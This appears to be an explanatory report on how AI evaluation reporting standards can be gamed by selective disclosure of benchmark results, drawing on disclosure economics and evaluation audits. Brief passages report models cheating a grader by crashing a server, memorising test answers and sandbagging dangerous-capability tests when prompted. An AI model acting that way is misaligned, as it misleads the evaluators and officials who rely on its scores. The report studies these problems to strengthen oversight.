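# Can Reporting Standards for AI Evaluations Be Gamed?

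## What reporting standards ask evaluators to disclose

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model or system. Companies publish the results when they release a model, governments use them to judge whether the model is dangerous, and customers use them to choose between products. A reporting standard is a list or format stating what the evaluator must disclose along with the result, such as which version of the model was tested and what instructions it received. Researchers and public bodies have proposed several since 2025, mostly as voluntary guidance.

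The standards exist because readers can learn very little from a score alone. They may or may not also prevent selective reporting, which means deciding what to publish, or how to present it, after seeing the results. An AI developer can cheaply repeat a test in many variants, and it usually holds the only records. Medical researchers have worked on the same problem in drug trials for decades, and psychologists and economists have tried their own remedies. For AI, the first thing to examine is how many choices lie behind a single published score.

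### From a question to a number

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed one of the more demanding standards and illustrated it with sample passages about an invented model called Apex 2.7. The passages do not all describe the same test, but together they show the usual steps.

The evaluators begin by asking whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. They cannot test that directly, so they ask a narrower question, whether the model gives PhD-level advice on laboratory techniques. Then they choose one benchmark over others to stand in for the original question. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The one in the sample has 48 questions, each with about six laboratory steps to check for errors.

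Next the evaluators choose a configuration, which is everything about the test that can vary while the benchmark stays the same. Apex 2.7 has versions with and without safety measures, so they choose which version to test. They also choose the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use, and a limit of 8,000 tokens (word fragments) and 45 seconds. Software called the harness feeds the tasks to the model, gives it the tools and collects its answers. A run is one execution of the evaluation on one model with one configuration. Careful evaluators do several runs of the same configuration, because language models answer with some randomness and the scores can differ.

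Written answers also need a judge. In the sample, a second language model compares each step of the answer with a reference answer and gives that step one point or none. It grades every question five times, and the evaluators keep the median score. A different judge or a more lenient rule would produce a different score from the same answers.

Finally, the report gives Apex 2.7 an average score of 47.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The number of runs behind that average is ten in one passage and five in another. The developer also got two higher scores with the same model on the same benchmark: 52.6% with extra scaffolding, meaning software that organises the model's work, and 63.7% with the scaffolding, more generous limits and the best of five attempts.

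A confidence interval accounts for luck in which questions were asked, but not for an evaluator trying several prompts and keeping one. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department, ISED, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, roughly where the score might land with a different set of similar questions, so a rival model that scores 87 may be no better.

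### What STREAM requires

STREAM is short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". A model report, also called a model card or system card, is the document a developer publishes about a new model. The first version of STREAM, from August 2025, covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities that could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

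It has 28 criteria. Some are alternatives (human graders or automatic ones, a human comparison group or none), so 19 to 23 apply to most tests. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. Information that appears elsewhere, such as in the paper that introduced the benchmark, does not count.

Three criteria concern the test's purpose. The developer must name the capability and the threat it relates to, and publish at least one sample question with an answer. For full credit, it must also give the scores that would indicate the dangerous capability is present or absent, and state whether the evaluators set those thresholds before or after running the test.

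Nine items cover the questions and the grading. The report must give the number of questions and, if the evaluators used only part of a benchmark, explain how they chose that part. It must note any departure from the scoring method the benchmark's designers recommend. If people grade the answers, the report should give their qualifications and say whether they graded blind and how much they agreed with each other. If a model grades the answers, the report must identify it, include a sample of its instructions, and state whether anyone checked its grades against those of human experts or another automatic grader.

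Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can on a test. It matters because a low score may be the result of a poor prompt. Developers must disclose the exact model version tested and how it relates to the one they released, which safeguards were active and whether anyone tried to get around them, and the elicitation methods. For full credit on the methods, they must report the sampling settings, the token or time limits, and how the evaluators designed the prompts. For the scores, STREAM requires suitable summary statistics (usually the mean and the maximum) with a reason for the choice, a measure of uncertainty with the number of runs, and results under alternative test conditions.

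Five criteria cover the comparison with human performance, or the reason for leaving it out. The last five concern interpretation. The developer states its conclusion about the model's risk, what evidence would have changed that conclusion, and whether it registered this interpretation in advance. It also predicts how performance might improve over the next few months, reports how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and describes any notable disagreement about the results.

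Some of this information would be dangerous to publish. A developer can therefore withhold a sensitive detail without losing credit if it states in the model report that it gave the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and if that party supplies a statement about it. McCaslin and colleagues mark the criteria where they expect this to happen, and let evaluators do the same for other criteria when they reasonably believe publication would harm the public. They also did not want the standard to force companies to reveal proprietary methods.

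The allowance is hard to object to when the detail is a laboratory protocol for a pathogen. But the developer makes the first judgment about what is sensitive, and the outside party vouches only for the material it received. If the developer doesn't hand over a set of runs, the outside party's statement can be accurate without covering them.

STREAM also grades only the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report on a badly flawed test can comply in full, as long as it gives outside reviewers enough information to find the flaws.

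### Shorter cards and government guidance

STREAM covers one kind of test in detail, while *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) aims to provide a card that developers can fill in quickly for any general-purpose model. The card lists the types of input and output tested, the languages tested, and each capability or safety benchmark with its metric, score and type of prompting. It also has space for outside risk assessments and footnotes. Dhar and colleagues based these fields on a review of 68 papers on reporting problems.

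Even so, they could not complete the card for any of the three models they tried. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found thirteen benchmark scores in the public documentation but could not establish the metric or the prompting for any of them. For Qwen3-4B-Base, six of eleven scores had no identifiable metric, and the release blog advertised training in 119 languages without making clear which had been tested. OLMo 2, an open model with much fuller documentation, had one safety score averaged over six datasets, so readers could not separate its results on toxicity from its results on bias.

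Despite the similar name, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a different project. Its public website assembles a record for each result from existing sources, so that evaluators do not have to fill in another form. The data on runs come from Every Eval Ever, a common format and community repository for evaluation results that launched in February 2026. Its fields include the model's settings and whether the evaluator was first-party (the model's own developer) or third-party (someone independent of it). A separate tool uses a language model to write descriptions of the benchmarks from their papers and code pages. The site shows readers which fields are empty, but it gives no grades and sets no pass mark.

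Audit Cards, another proposal from 2025, cover the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the resources available and any independent review.

Government bodies have so far written advice about good practice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first draft of a document known as NIST AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026. NIST is the US standards agency. The draft groups voluntary practices under three headings: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on March 31. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), joint guidance from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, was still citing the January draft. NIST has since moved on to another kind of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating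 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a second draft for comment in November. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI, and uplift studies measure how much a model helps people carry out a task.)

The Canadian guidance sets a shorter minimum. ISED wants evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the result's limits and uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. It also sets out more levels of access than STREAM does. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can see more, and the developer may need everything, including the weaknesses found. ISED recommends keeping part of each benchmark private, because developers may otherwise train models on the questions. It also warns that overly rigid reporting formats could encourage gaming.

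### How much evaluators disclose now

Reuel and colleagues used their system to audit about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They first checked whether each record included the minimum information needed to repeat the test. For an ordinary benchmark, that meant two settings: the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum number of tokens. Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, required a few more. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required field.

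They also scored each benchmark's documentation against a list of 28 fields. The median score was 10.7%, or three fields. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no other result to compare it with.

For 180 pairs, both the developer and an independent evaluator had reported results. The developers' records for these pairs contained 0.0% of the basic settings, and the independent evaluators' records contained 16.6%. Scores also differed between sources. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same metric, the gap exceeded the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues had set. That threshold does not account for chance variation, and as the Canadian example shows, a test of 100 questions can easily produce gaps of that size by chance.

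These figures describe a database, and some of the gaps in it probably arose when records were added. The records come from software that converts the output of common harnesses, automatic copying from leaderboards, and uploads from contributors. A record copied from a leaderboard includes the score but can lack the temperature, even if the developer gave it in an appendix to its model report.

The uniformity of some results suggests the same thing. Two fields for agent tests are missing from every record, and the developers' share in the paired comparison is exactly zero. It seems at least as likely that the import process missed the fields as that no developer disclosed anything. Independent evaluators also often use public harnesses, which can record settings automatically, whether or not anyone prints them in a report. Part of the difference between 0.0% and 16.6% may therefore arise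 because third-party results were exported from logs while developers' results were copied from tables.

The median of 10.7% is even weaker evidence. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the database. For the other two thirds, every field that depends on a description had to be blank, and the median benchmark is almost certainly one of these. It may be well documented in a paper that the system had not processed. The 98.2% figure also depends on coverage, since the database leaves out independent results that nobody submitted. EvalEval, the research coalition behind the project, asks outside evaluators to submit theirs.

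Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record itself and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That may be right, but it does not separate what the sources omitted from what the original reports omitted. In case studies of three models, Dhar and colleagues searched technical reports, model cards, blogs and code repositories by hand and still could not find basic facts, so the original reports do have gaps. Three models are far too few to show how large those gaps are, but reading the documents behind a few hundred randomly chosen records could.

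### Which fields would expose an unpublished result

If every evaluator filled in every field honestly, a reader would know a great deal about the published score but might not learn about the scores the evaluator decided not to publish.

Most of the fields, such as the model version, prompt, token limit, grader's qualifications and confidence interval, describe only the reported result and do not reveal unpublished work. The lists from Dhar and colleagues and ISED contain only fields of this kind, although a declared conflict of interest gives the reader a reason to ask what was left out. On a generous reading, five of STREAM's 28 criteria concern unpublished work, but only one of the five calls for its scores.

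| Field | Source | What an honest answer could reveal | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results under alternative test conditions | McCaslin and colleagues | Scores from other configurations | Covers major, safety-relevant variations; a change in sampling is usually not enough |
| How the evaluators designed the prompts | McCaslin and colleagues | That they tried other prompts | No scores required |
| Other important evidence behind the conclusion | McCaslin and colleagues | That other tests exist | The developer decides what is important |
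| Whether score limits and interpretations predate the results (two criteria) | McCaslin and colleagues | A change in what counts as a worrying score | Extra runs stay invisible |
| Link to a preregistration, a plan fixed before the data are seen | Reuel and colleagues | Planned tests that never appeared | Filled in for 0.0% of benchmarks |
| Log of each change to the test and its effect on results | International Network | Scores from earlier versions | Written for third-party evaluators, and only for deliberate refinement of the test |

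Of these disclosures, the log of changes is closest to what a suspicious reader would want. The International Network recommends it because refining a prompt between runs is often legitimate, and others need to see the earlier versions to judge whether the final one was fair. But the guidance is for independent evaluators, who have less reason than developers to hide a bad score.

Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out most information of this kind. Their wider framework includes pilot runs and commitments made before testing, but the website collects only what is likely to appear in published documents and leaves the rest to separate preregistration systems. They feared that evaluators would not adopt a format that required unpublished information. The choice is a sensible way to encourage adoption, but it excludes the facts that would expose selective reporting.

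For full credit, STREAM requires a report to give the number of runs, but only those "included for the statistics reported". A developer that ran the benchmark forty times and averaged ten of those runs can write "ten" and receive the point, and a reader could easily take ten for the total number of runs.

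## How a complete and truthful report can still mislead

The developer that averaged ten of its forty runs, and reported only that it had averaged ten, made no false statement. Gaming a report means filling in every required field truthfully but leaving a reasonable reader with a false belief because of a choice someone made after seeing the results.

The timing matters because a choice made without knowing the scores can't systematically favour the good ones, though it may be a poor choice for other reasons. Scores here include early ones, such as those from a trial run or from checks during training.

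The definition of gaming does not require intent to deceive. An evaluator may sincerely believe that the best run is the representative one and that bad luck spoiled the others. The reader ends up with the same inflated number either way, and outsiders can't check the evaluator's motives. The drawback is that "gaming" sounds like an accusation that some of the people it covers will not deserve.

### Gaming the evaluation, fraud and honest omission

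Gaming an evaluation changes the score without changing the ability the test is meant to measure, so the score misleads even if the developer publishes every run.

Training on the test questions is the best-known way to make a complete and truthful report misleading. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 papers and articles critical of benchmarks, describes a 2023 test by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a coding competition site. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted later, which suggests that it had memorised the earlier answers.

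A model can also exploit a flawed grader. Hamin and Edelman, writing for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in November 2025, searched the center's old evaluation logs for cheating by models. One cybersecurity benchmark asked models to exploit a particular software flaw, but in at least 4.8% of its logs, the model got credit by crashing the server instead. On two other benchmarks, they found cheating in less than half a percent of logs.

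Scores can also be misleadingly low. A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, or a developer may deliberately make it underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their scores on tests of harmless ones.

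Flawed evaluations and selective reporting need different remedies. Fresh questions and a better grader would fix many of these evaluations, but they would not stop a developer from publishing only its best runs. Publishing every run would not help if the model had memorised the answers. Both problems can also occur together, for example when a developer sees in the logs that its model crashed the server and publishes the score without mentioning the crash.

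Fraud requires a false statement, such as a claim that the published runs were the only ones. An honest omission doesn't depend on the results, as when someone forgets to record the sampling temperature, or drops a benchmark for lack of space before anyone has scored it. Readers may still draw the wrong conclusion, but there is no reason to expect their errors to favour the developer.

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, a 2024 paper by Gavin Leech and co-authors, lists more than forty practices that fall short of fraud and groups them into contamination, cherry-picking and misreporting. Contamination, where test material gets into the training data, is a way of gaming the evaluation. Much of the cherry-picking category fits the definition of gaming a report.

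### Three invented reports

Suppose a company tests its model on eight benchmarks of medical knowledge. The model beats its main rival on three and loses on five. The company games its report by publishing only the three wins, with the correct model version, prompts, token limits, number of runs and confidence intervals. A hospital that read the report would reasonably conclude that this model knows more medicine than the rival.

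A second company publishes the same scores on the same three benchmarks. It chose them before testing began, because its hospital customers had asked for them, and it ran no others. Three benchmarks may be too few to settle which model is better, but the company has not gamed the report, because it did not pick the benchmarks for their scores. It would have gamed the report if it had seen during training which medical benchmarks its model did well on and had steered its customers towards those.

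The two reports could be identical word for word. An assessor who reads only the document has to give both companies the same marks.

In the third case, which is harder, evaluators find that their model scores 31% on a coding benchmark, against 40% for a rival model on the same harness. The result looks wrong to them, so they read the logs and find that the harness cut off a fifth of their model's answers halfway through. They fix the fault, rerun the test and publish 44% next to the rival's 40%. The new score is the better estimate of what their model can do, and hardly anyone would want them to publish 31% instead. But they didn't read the rival's logs, because its score hadn't disappointed them, and the same fault may have cut off its answers too.

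The report is sound as an account of the company's own model. But if the fault lowered the rival's score enough to change the ranking, the comparison fits the definition of gaming, even though everyone acted in good faith. Whether someone has gamed a report can therefore depend on which of its claims the reader relies on. If the evaluators had also published the 31% figure and the reason for the rerun, a careful reader would have known to ask whether the fault had affected the rival's score.

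### Why compliance does not limit the bias

The case against relying on reporting standards alone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A reporting standard governs the results that a developer publishes.
2. The developer decides which results to publish after seeing them.
3. Readers cannot see what else the developer ran.
4. So a reader who knows only that a report complies cannot tell how far its scores are from a fair summary of all the results.

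The first premise has a few exceptions, such as STREAM's criterion on alternative test conditions. The second applies when a developer tests its own model, but fails when an independent body runs the test and has committed to publishing the results regardless of what they show. The third is true of most AI evaluations today, but a public register of planned tests could make it false.

The conclusion is also fairly narrow. Compliance still helps a reader to spot a weak prompt or a tiny sample.

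### The objection that silence gives the developer away

Many economists would dispute that the conclusion follows from the premises. Readers know that developers prefer to publish good news, so they can treat a missing result as bad news. Developers will then publish even mediocre results so that readers don't suspect worse ones.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has data about a product and a buyer who decides how much to buy. The salesman may withhold any of the data but may not falsify it. Milgrom proved that the salesman discloses everything relevant to the decision in every equilibrium where the buyer draws sensible conclusions from each report. Economists call this result unraveling. Milgrom noted that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument.

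Suppose that a model's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that every developer has a test result showing its model's exact quality. If readers assumed that every model with unpublished results had the average quality of 0.5, every developer with a model above 0.5 would gain by publishing. The models still unpublished would then average 0.25, so developers with models above 0.25 would publish too. The average would fall to 0.125, and so on until only the developers of the very worst models had nothing to gain from publishing.

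If AI evaluation worked like this, a standard would not need to ask for unpublished scores. It probably does work this way for a few benchmarks so well known that everyone assumes the developer ran them. But Milgrom's proof explicitly assumes that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that others model the case where the buyer cannot verify how much data the salesman has.

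He examined a case in which the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer is as suspicious as before but no longer learns everything. A model report with room for a dozen scores has the same limitation, even if readers know how many tests the developer ran.

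### When readers do not know whether a result exists

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) offered two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not harm the business. In the influential one, investors are unsure whether the manager has any information to release, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

One change to the example above is enough to show the effect. Each developer now has a result with probability p, and readers can't tell which developers have one. A developer without a result has to stay silent. A developer with one publishes it if it is better than t, the value readers place on silence, and hides it otherwise.

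The silent developers are then a mixture. A share 1 − p of all developers have no result, and their average quality is 0.5. A further share p × t have a result below t and hide it, and their average quality is t/2. Rational readers value silence at the average of the whole mixture:

((1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2) / ((1 − p) + p × t)

A developer whose result is exactly t must gain nothing by either publishing or hiding it, so this average has to equal t. Solving for t gives

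t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Chance that a developer holds a result (p) | Developers hide results below (t) | Share of developers who are silent | Share of silent developers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As p approaches 1, the cut-off falls to 0 and Milgrom's result holds again. When p is below 1, some developers always hide bad results, however clever the readers are.

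Rational readers value silent developers correctly on average, but they can be badly wrong about a particular one. At p = 0.5, they value every silent developer at 0.41, which is the true average for the group. A developer hiding a result of 0.05 therefore gets the same value as one with an excellent model that nobody has tested. This may be tolerable for an investor who holds shares in a hundred companies, but it is much less tolerable for an official deciding whether a particular model is dangerous.

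Readers do worse if they are naive, meaning that they draw no conclusion from silence and value every silent developer at 0.5. Developers then hide every result below 0.5. At p = 0.5, the true average for silent developers is 0.42, so naive readers overestimate it by 0.08. At p = 0.9, the true average falls to 0.30 and the error grows to 0.20. More testing therefore leads to more disclosure when readers are sceptical, but to larger errors about silent developers when readers are naive.

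In this model, public knowledge that a test took place forces disclosure, because p is then 1 and hiding the result no longer works. Partial knowledge also helps readers. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye let each investor find out with some probability whether the firm had received information, and showed that the cut-off for hiding falls steadily as that probability rises. Kasy and Spiess (2022) reached a related conclusion about research in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*. They modelled a decision-maker who relies on truthful but selective reports from an analyst with different aims, and found that statistical decision rules need a plan filed in advance to work as intended.

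The example leaves out the developer's influence over the test. In Shishkin (2022), *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, the party seeking approval designs a test that sometimes produces no evidence, and can hide bad evidence by claiming the test produced none. If the test fails to produce evidence often enough, that party chooses a pass/fail test, which reveals only whether quality is above a threshold.

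### Visible tests can also mean fewer tests

If companies know that everyone will see their tests, they may run fewer of them. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a company and a regulator who both initially want to keep a product on the market, but the regulator has the stricter safety standard. Testing is free and may reveal for certain, at any moment, whether the product is safe. The longer it reveals nothing, the worse the product looks.

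When the regulator can watch the testing, a company with a low enough standard stops just before the regulator would want the product withdrawn. When testing is hidden, the company keeps testing until the deadline and reports only if it finds proof that the product is unsafe. The regulator would not have received that proof if the company had stopped early. Herresthal found that hidden testing is better for both sides when their standards are far apart, provided the regulator is inclined enough to keep the product. When the standards are close, the company tests just as much either way, and the regulator is better off watching.

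The result holds only if the company wants to withdraw a product it knows to be unsafe and has no other reason to test. AI developers need scores to improve their models, so they would probably keep running most ordinary benchmarks publicly. The worry is more plausible for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a developer may have little commercial reason to run them and a bad result could delay a release.

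### Do real readers discount silence?

Experiments suggest that people allow for undisclosed information, but too little. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had one group of participants decide whether to disclose private information to another. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

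In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to a model report, where the sender has more evidence than they can include. The 414 participants were students at two New York universities. Each sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and drew some balls from it, each marked A, B, C or D. As made up 45% of the balls in red urns and 10% in yellow ones. The sender could show the receiver at most one ball in some versions of the game and at most three in others. The more confident the receiver was that the urn was red, the more the sender earned.

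Receivers who saw a single A put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average when the sender had drawn only that ball. When the sender had drawn fifty balls and picked one to show, the average fell to 64%. Receivers allowed for the sender's choice, but not enough. Fifty balls from a yellow urn include at least one A more than 99% of the time, so if every sender had shown the best ball, an A would have been almost worthless as evidence. Some senders with a yellow urn held back their misleading As, but even allowing for that, receivers guessed about ten percentage points too high when the sender had drawn fifty balls.

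Receivers made errors of similar size when senders showed them nothing. In the versions where senders could show every ball they drew, receivers who saw none guessed 10 to 15 points too high. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, another experiment, let senders disclose two attributes instead of one. Senders expected receivers to be more suspicious of someone who disclosed only one, but receivers were not. A reader who sees a coding score and no safety score in a model report may make the same mistake.

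It is hard to know how far these results apply to readers of model reports. Analysts at a rival company have more at stake and more expertise than students earning about $30 a session. But the students in the urn experiment knew how many balls the sender had drawn and saw all of them after each round. Readers of a model report rarely get either kind of information.

Farina and colleagues also considered requiring senders to show as many balls as they were allowed. They concluded that this would do very little where senders had more balls than they could show, because those senders were already showing 95% to 100% of the permitted number. The rule would still let them choose which balls to show.

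Raising the limit from one ball to three helped when senders had drawn ten balls, increasing the correlation between the receivers' guesses and the true colour from 0.26 to 0.62. When senders had drawn fifty, the correlation was 0.23 with one ball and 0.15 with three, a difference that was not statistically significant.

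## Choosing which benchmarks to publish

A developer can test a new model on many benchmarks and publish only the scores it likes. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. These scores covered only 10.3% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Many of the gaps must be innocent, because a benchmark may be newer than the model, or may test images when the model reads only text. But a reader can't tell those gaps from the ones a developer left because it disliked the score.

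### Forms of selection

The simplest form of selection is to leave out a whole benchmark, as the first medical company did. A developer can also publish only part of one. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) uses the term "silent subsetting" for cases where a report presents a partial evaluation as a full one. A developer that names the subset can still choose the results that favor its model. For example, if it tests the model in fourteen languages, it can publish the average of the best five and name all five correctly.

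Developers can also choose which metric to headline for a benchmark. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, can be scored by accuracy or by how often the model's mistakes follow a stereotype, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. A related practice in medicine is called outcome switching, where a trial replaces the measure it had planned to report without disclosing the change. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists the benchmarks reported for recent commercial releases. BBQ accuracy was either the only bias metric or one of two for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic chose accuracy because of the results it gave.

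Developers can also choose which rival models to include in a comparison. A model that ranks third appears to be the best if the table leaves out the two models ahead of it. A developer can also include a strong rival but report a low score for it, for example by copying an old number that someone obtained with a poor prompt. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models anyone can download) and found that developers had rerun the rival models under a single setup in only 8. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that claimed large gains from a training method. The replicators found that the papers reported much lower scores for the models before this training than other sources did, which accounted for the apparent gains.

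Adding benchmarks can mislead too. High scores on four variants of the same coding benchmark look like four separate wins, and a simple average counts coding four times.

### What the choice is worth

Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally able one on 20 independent benchmarks. Its model scores higher on some and lower on others. The score differences follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points.

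The developer ranks the 20 differences and publishes the best six. Among 20 draws from a normal distribution, the six highest lie, on average, 1.87, 1.41, 1.13, 0.92, 0.75 and 0.59 standard deviations above the mean. The average of the six is 1.11 standard deviations, so the model appears to lead by about 2.2 points.

In 98% of cases, the developer will have at least six wins to choose from and can publish a table in which its model never loses. The model's average lead would also look statistically significant under the usual test, which assumes that the six benchmarks were picked in advance. Under that assumption, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.8 points, and a gap of at least 2.2 points in either direction would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

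The apparent lead is smaller if the benchmarks are correlated. Each difference then has a part shared by all 20 benchmarks and a part specific to one. The shared part raises or lowers every difference together, so the developer gains nothing from it by picking some benchmarks over others. If every pair of differences has correlation ρ, the apparent lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

| Benchmarks published, out of 20 | Average lead if independent | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 0.8 |
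|---|---|---|---|
| Best 3 | 2.9 points | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Best 6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Best 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| All but the worst 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| All 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scores on real benchmarks are strongly correlated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fitted a statistical model that gives each AI model a single capability number, and that number predicts most of its scores well. This result doesn't give a value for ρ, because scores move together largely because some models are much better than others at nearly everything, and the two models in the example are equally able. They differ only in specialisation, which tends to affect groups of benchmarks together. The same paper cites an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second pattern in the scores, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which is common among Claude models.

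Correlation between benchmarks protects the reader less when it is concentrated in clusters than when it is spread evenly. If the 20 benchmarks were four groups of five near-duplicates, the developer could publish its best group and one benchmark from its second-best, and the average lead would still be 1.8 points.

### How benchmark lists differ and change

*SLR-Eval* (2026) includes the fullest record of which benchmarks developers report for recent models, though it covers only coding. It surveyed the announcements, model cards and system cards for 39 releases from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI between October 2025 and October 2026. Together, the releases reported 26 public coding benchmarks, but the average release reported only four or five. Three benchmarks (Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE) appeared in at least one release from every developer, while 14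 were each reported by only one developer.

These counts show how much freedom developers have, but not how they use it. DeepSWE came out in May 2026, so earlier releases could not have included it. The survey also doesn't compare a developer's lists across releases or identify benchmarks that a developer ran but left out.

Comparing sources reveals a few changes in which benchmarks are published. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* lists MMLU, a long-established test of general knowledge, among the benchmarks for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By August, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, though the two papers may treat variants of MMLU differently. The most likely reason for dropping MMLU is that several leading models already scored above 90%.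 But it is also one of the benchmarks on which the Indian models in the second paper do best, so omitting it removes a comparison in which they would look close to the leaders. That paper notes that a developer may drop a benchmark for strategic reasons or because of cost, and neither company's motive is known.

Developers have also added benchmarks that nobody else can run. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, with no scores for other companies' models. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 included an internal coding test that compared it only with the previous Claude model. A company may have good reasons to keep test questions private, but it then controls the benchmark, chooses which rivals to include and decides whether to publish the results.

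*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. This is the closest thing to an insider's admission, though it concerns which model to use for each benchmark rather than which benchmarks to publish.

Some evidence points the other way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared capability estimates from nine recent benchmarks that leading developers had reported with estimates from ten that they had not. Models appeared roughly two to three months more advanced on the reported benchmarks, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is reassuring about inflated scores on popular benchmarks, but it is much weaker evidence against selective omission, because a benchmark counted as reported if any one of eight developers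 had ever published a score on it. If each developer hid its own worst results and published scores on the benchmarks its rivals were hiding, nearly every benchmark would count as reported and the comparison would not detect the omissions.

### When a benchmark's name promises too much

The choice is wider still because many benchmarks claim to measure the same thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with a team of 29 experts to review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, mostly from recent years. They examined construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability the benchmark claims to measure.

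Of the reviewed benchmarks that defined the ability they tested, 47.8% used a contested definition, meaning that the concept, such as harmlessness, has many possible meanings or no clear one. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they depend on the reviewers' judgments, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 papers that two reviewers read independently.

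GSM8K, one of the better benchmarks, shows how the problem arises. It consists of school mathematics word problems. Its creators describe it as useful for probing informal reasoning and say that its difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension. Bean and colleagues judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want people to be clearer when they use it as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

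About 80 of the benchmarks in the review (18.5%) were about reasoning. A developer that wants to claim progress in reasoning can publish scores only from the few its model does well on, and each will be described as a reasoning benchmark. A reporting standard that requires each benchmark's name, version and number of questions doesn't limit this choice.

### Good reasons to drop a benchmark: the case of SWE-bench Verified

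Developers sometimes need to retire benchmarks. Once every leading model scores above 90%, the differences between their scores may mostly reflect errors in the questions. A benchmark also measures ability poorly if models have seen the answers in training, or if correct answers are marked wrong.

OpenAI gave the last two reasons when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark, in February 2026. For each problem, the model must fix a bug or add a feature that the programmers of a public software project once dealt with themselves, and the project's own tests grade the model's code. OpenAI had created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers check 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently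 in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, such as tests that required a function name the problem never mentioned.

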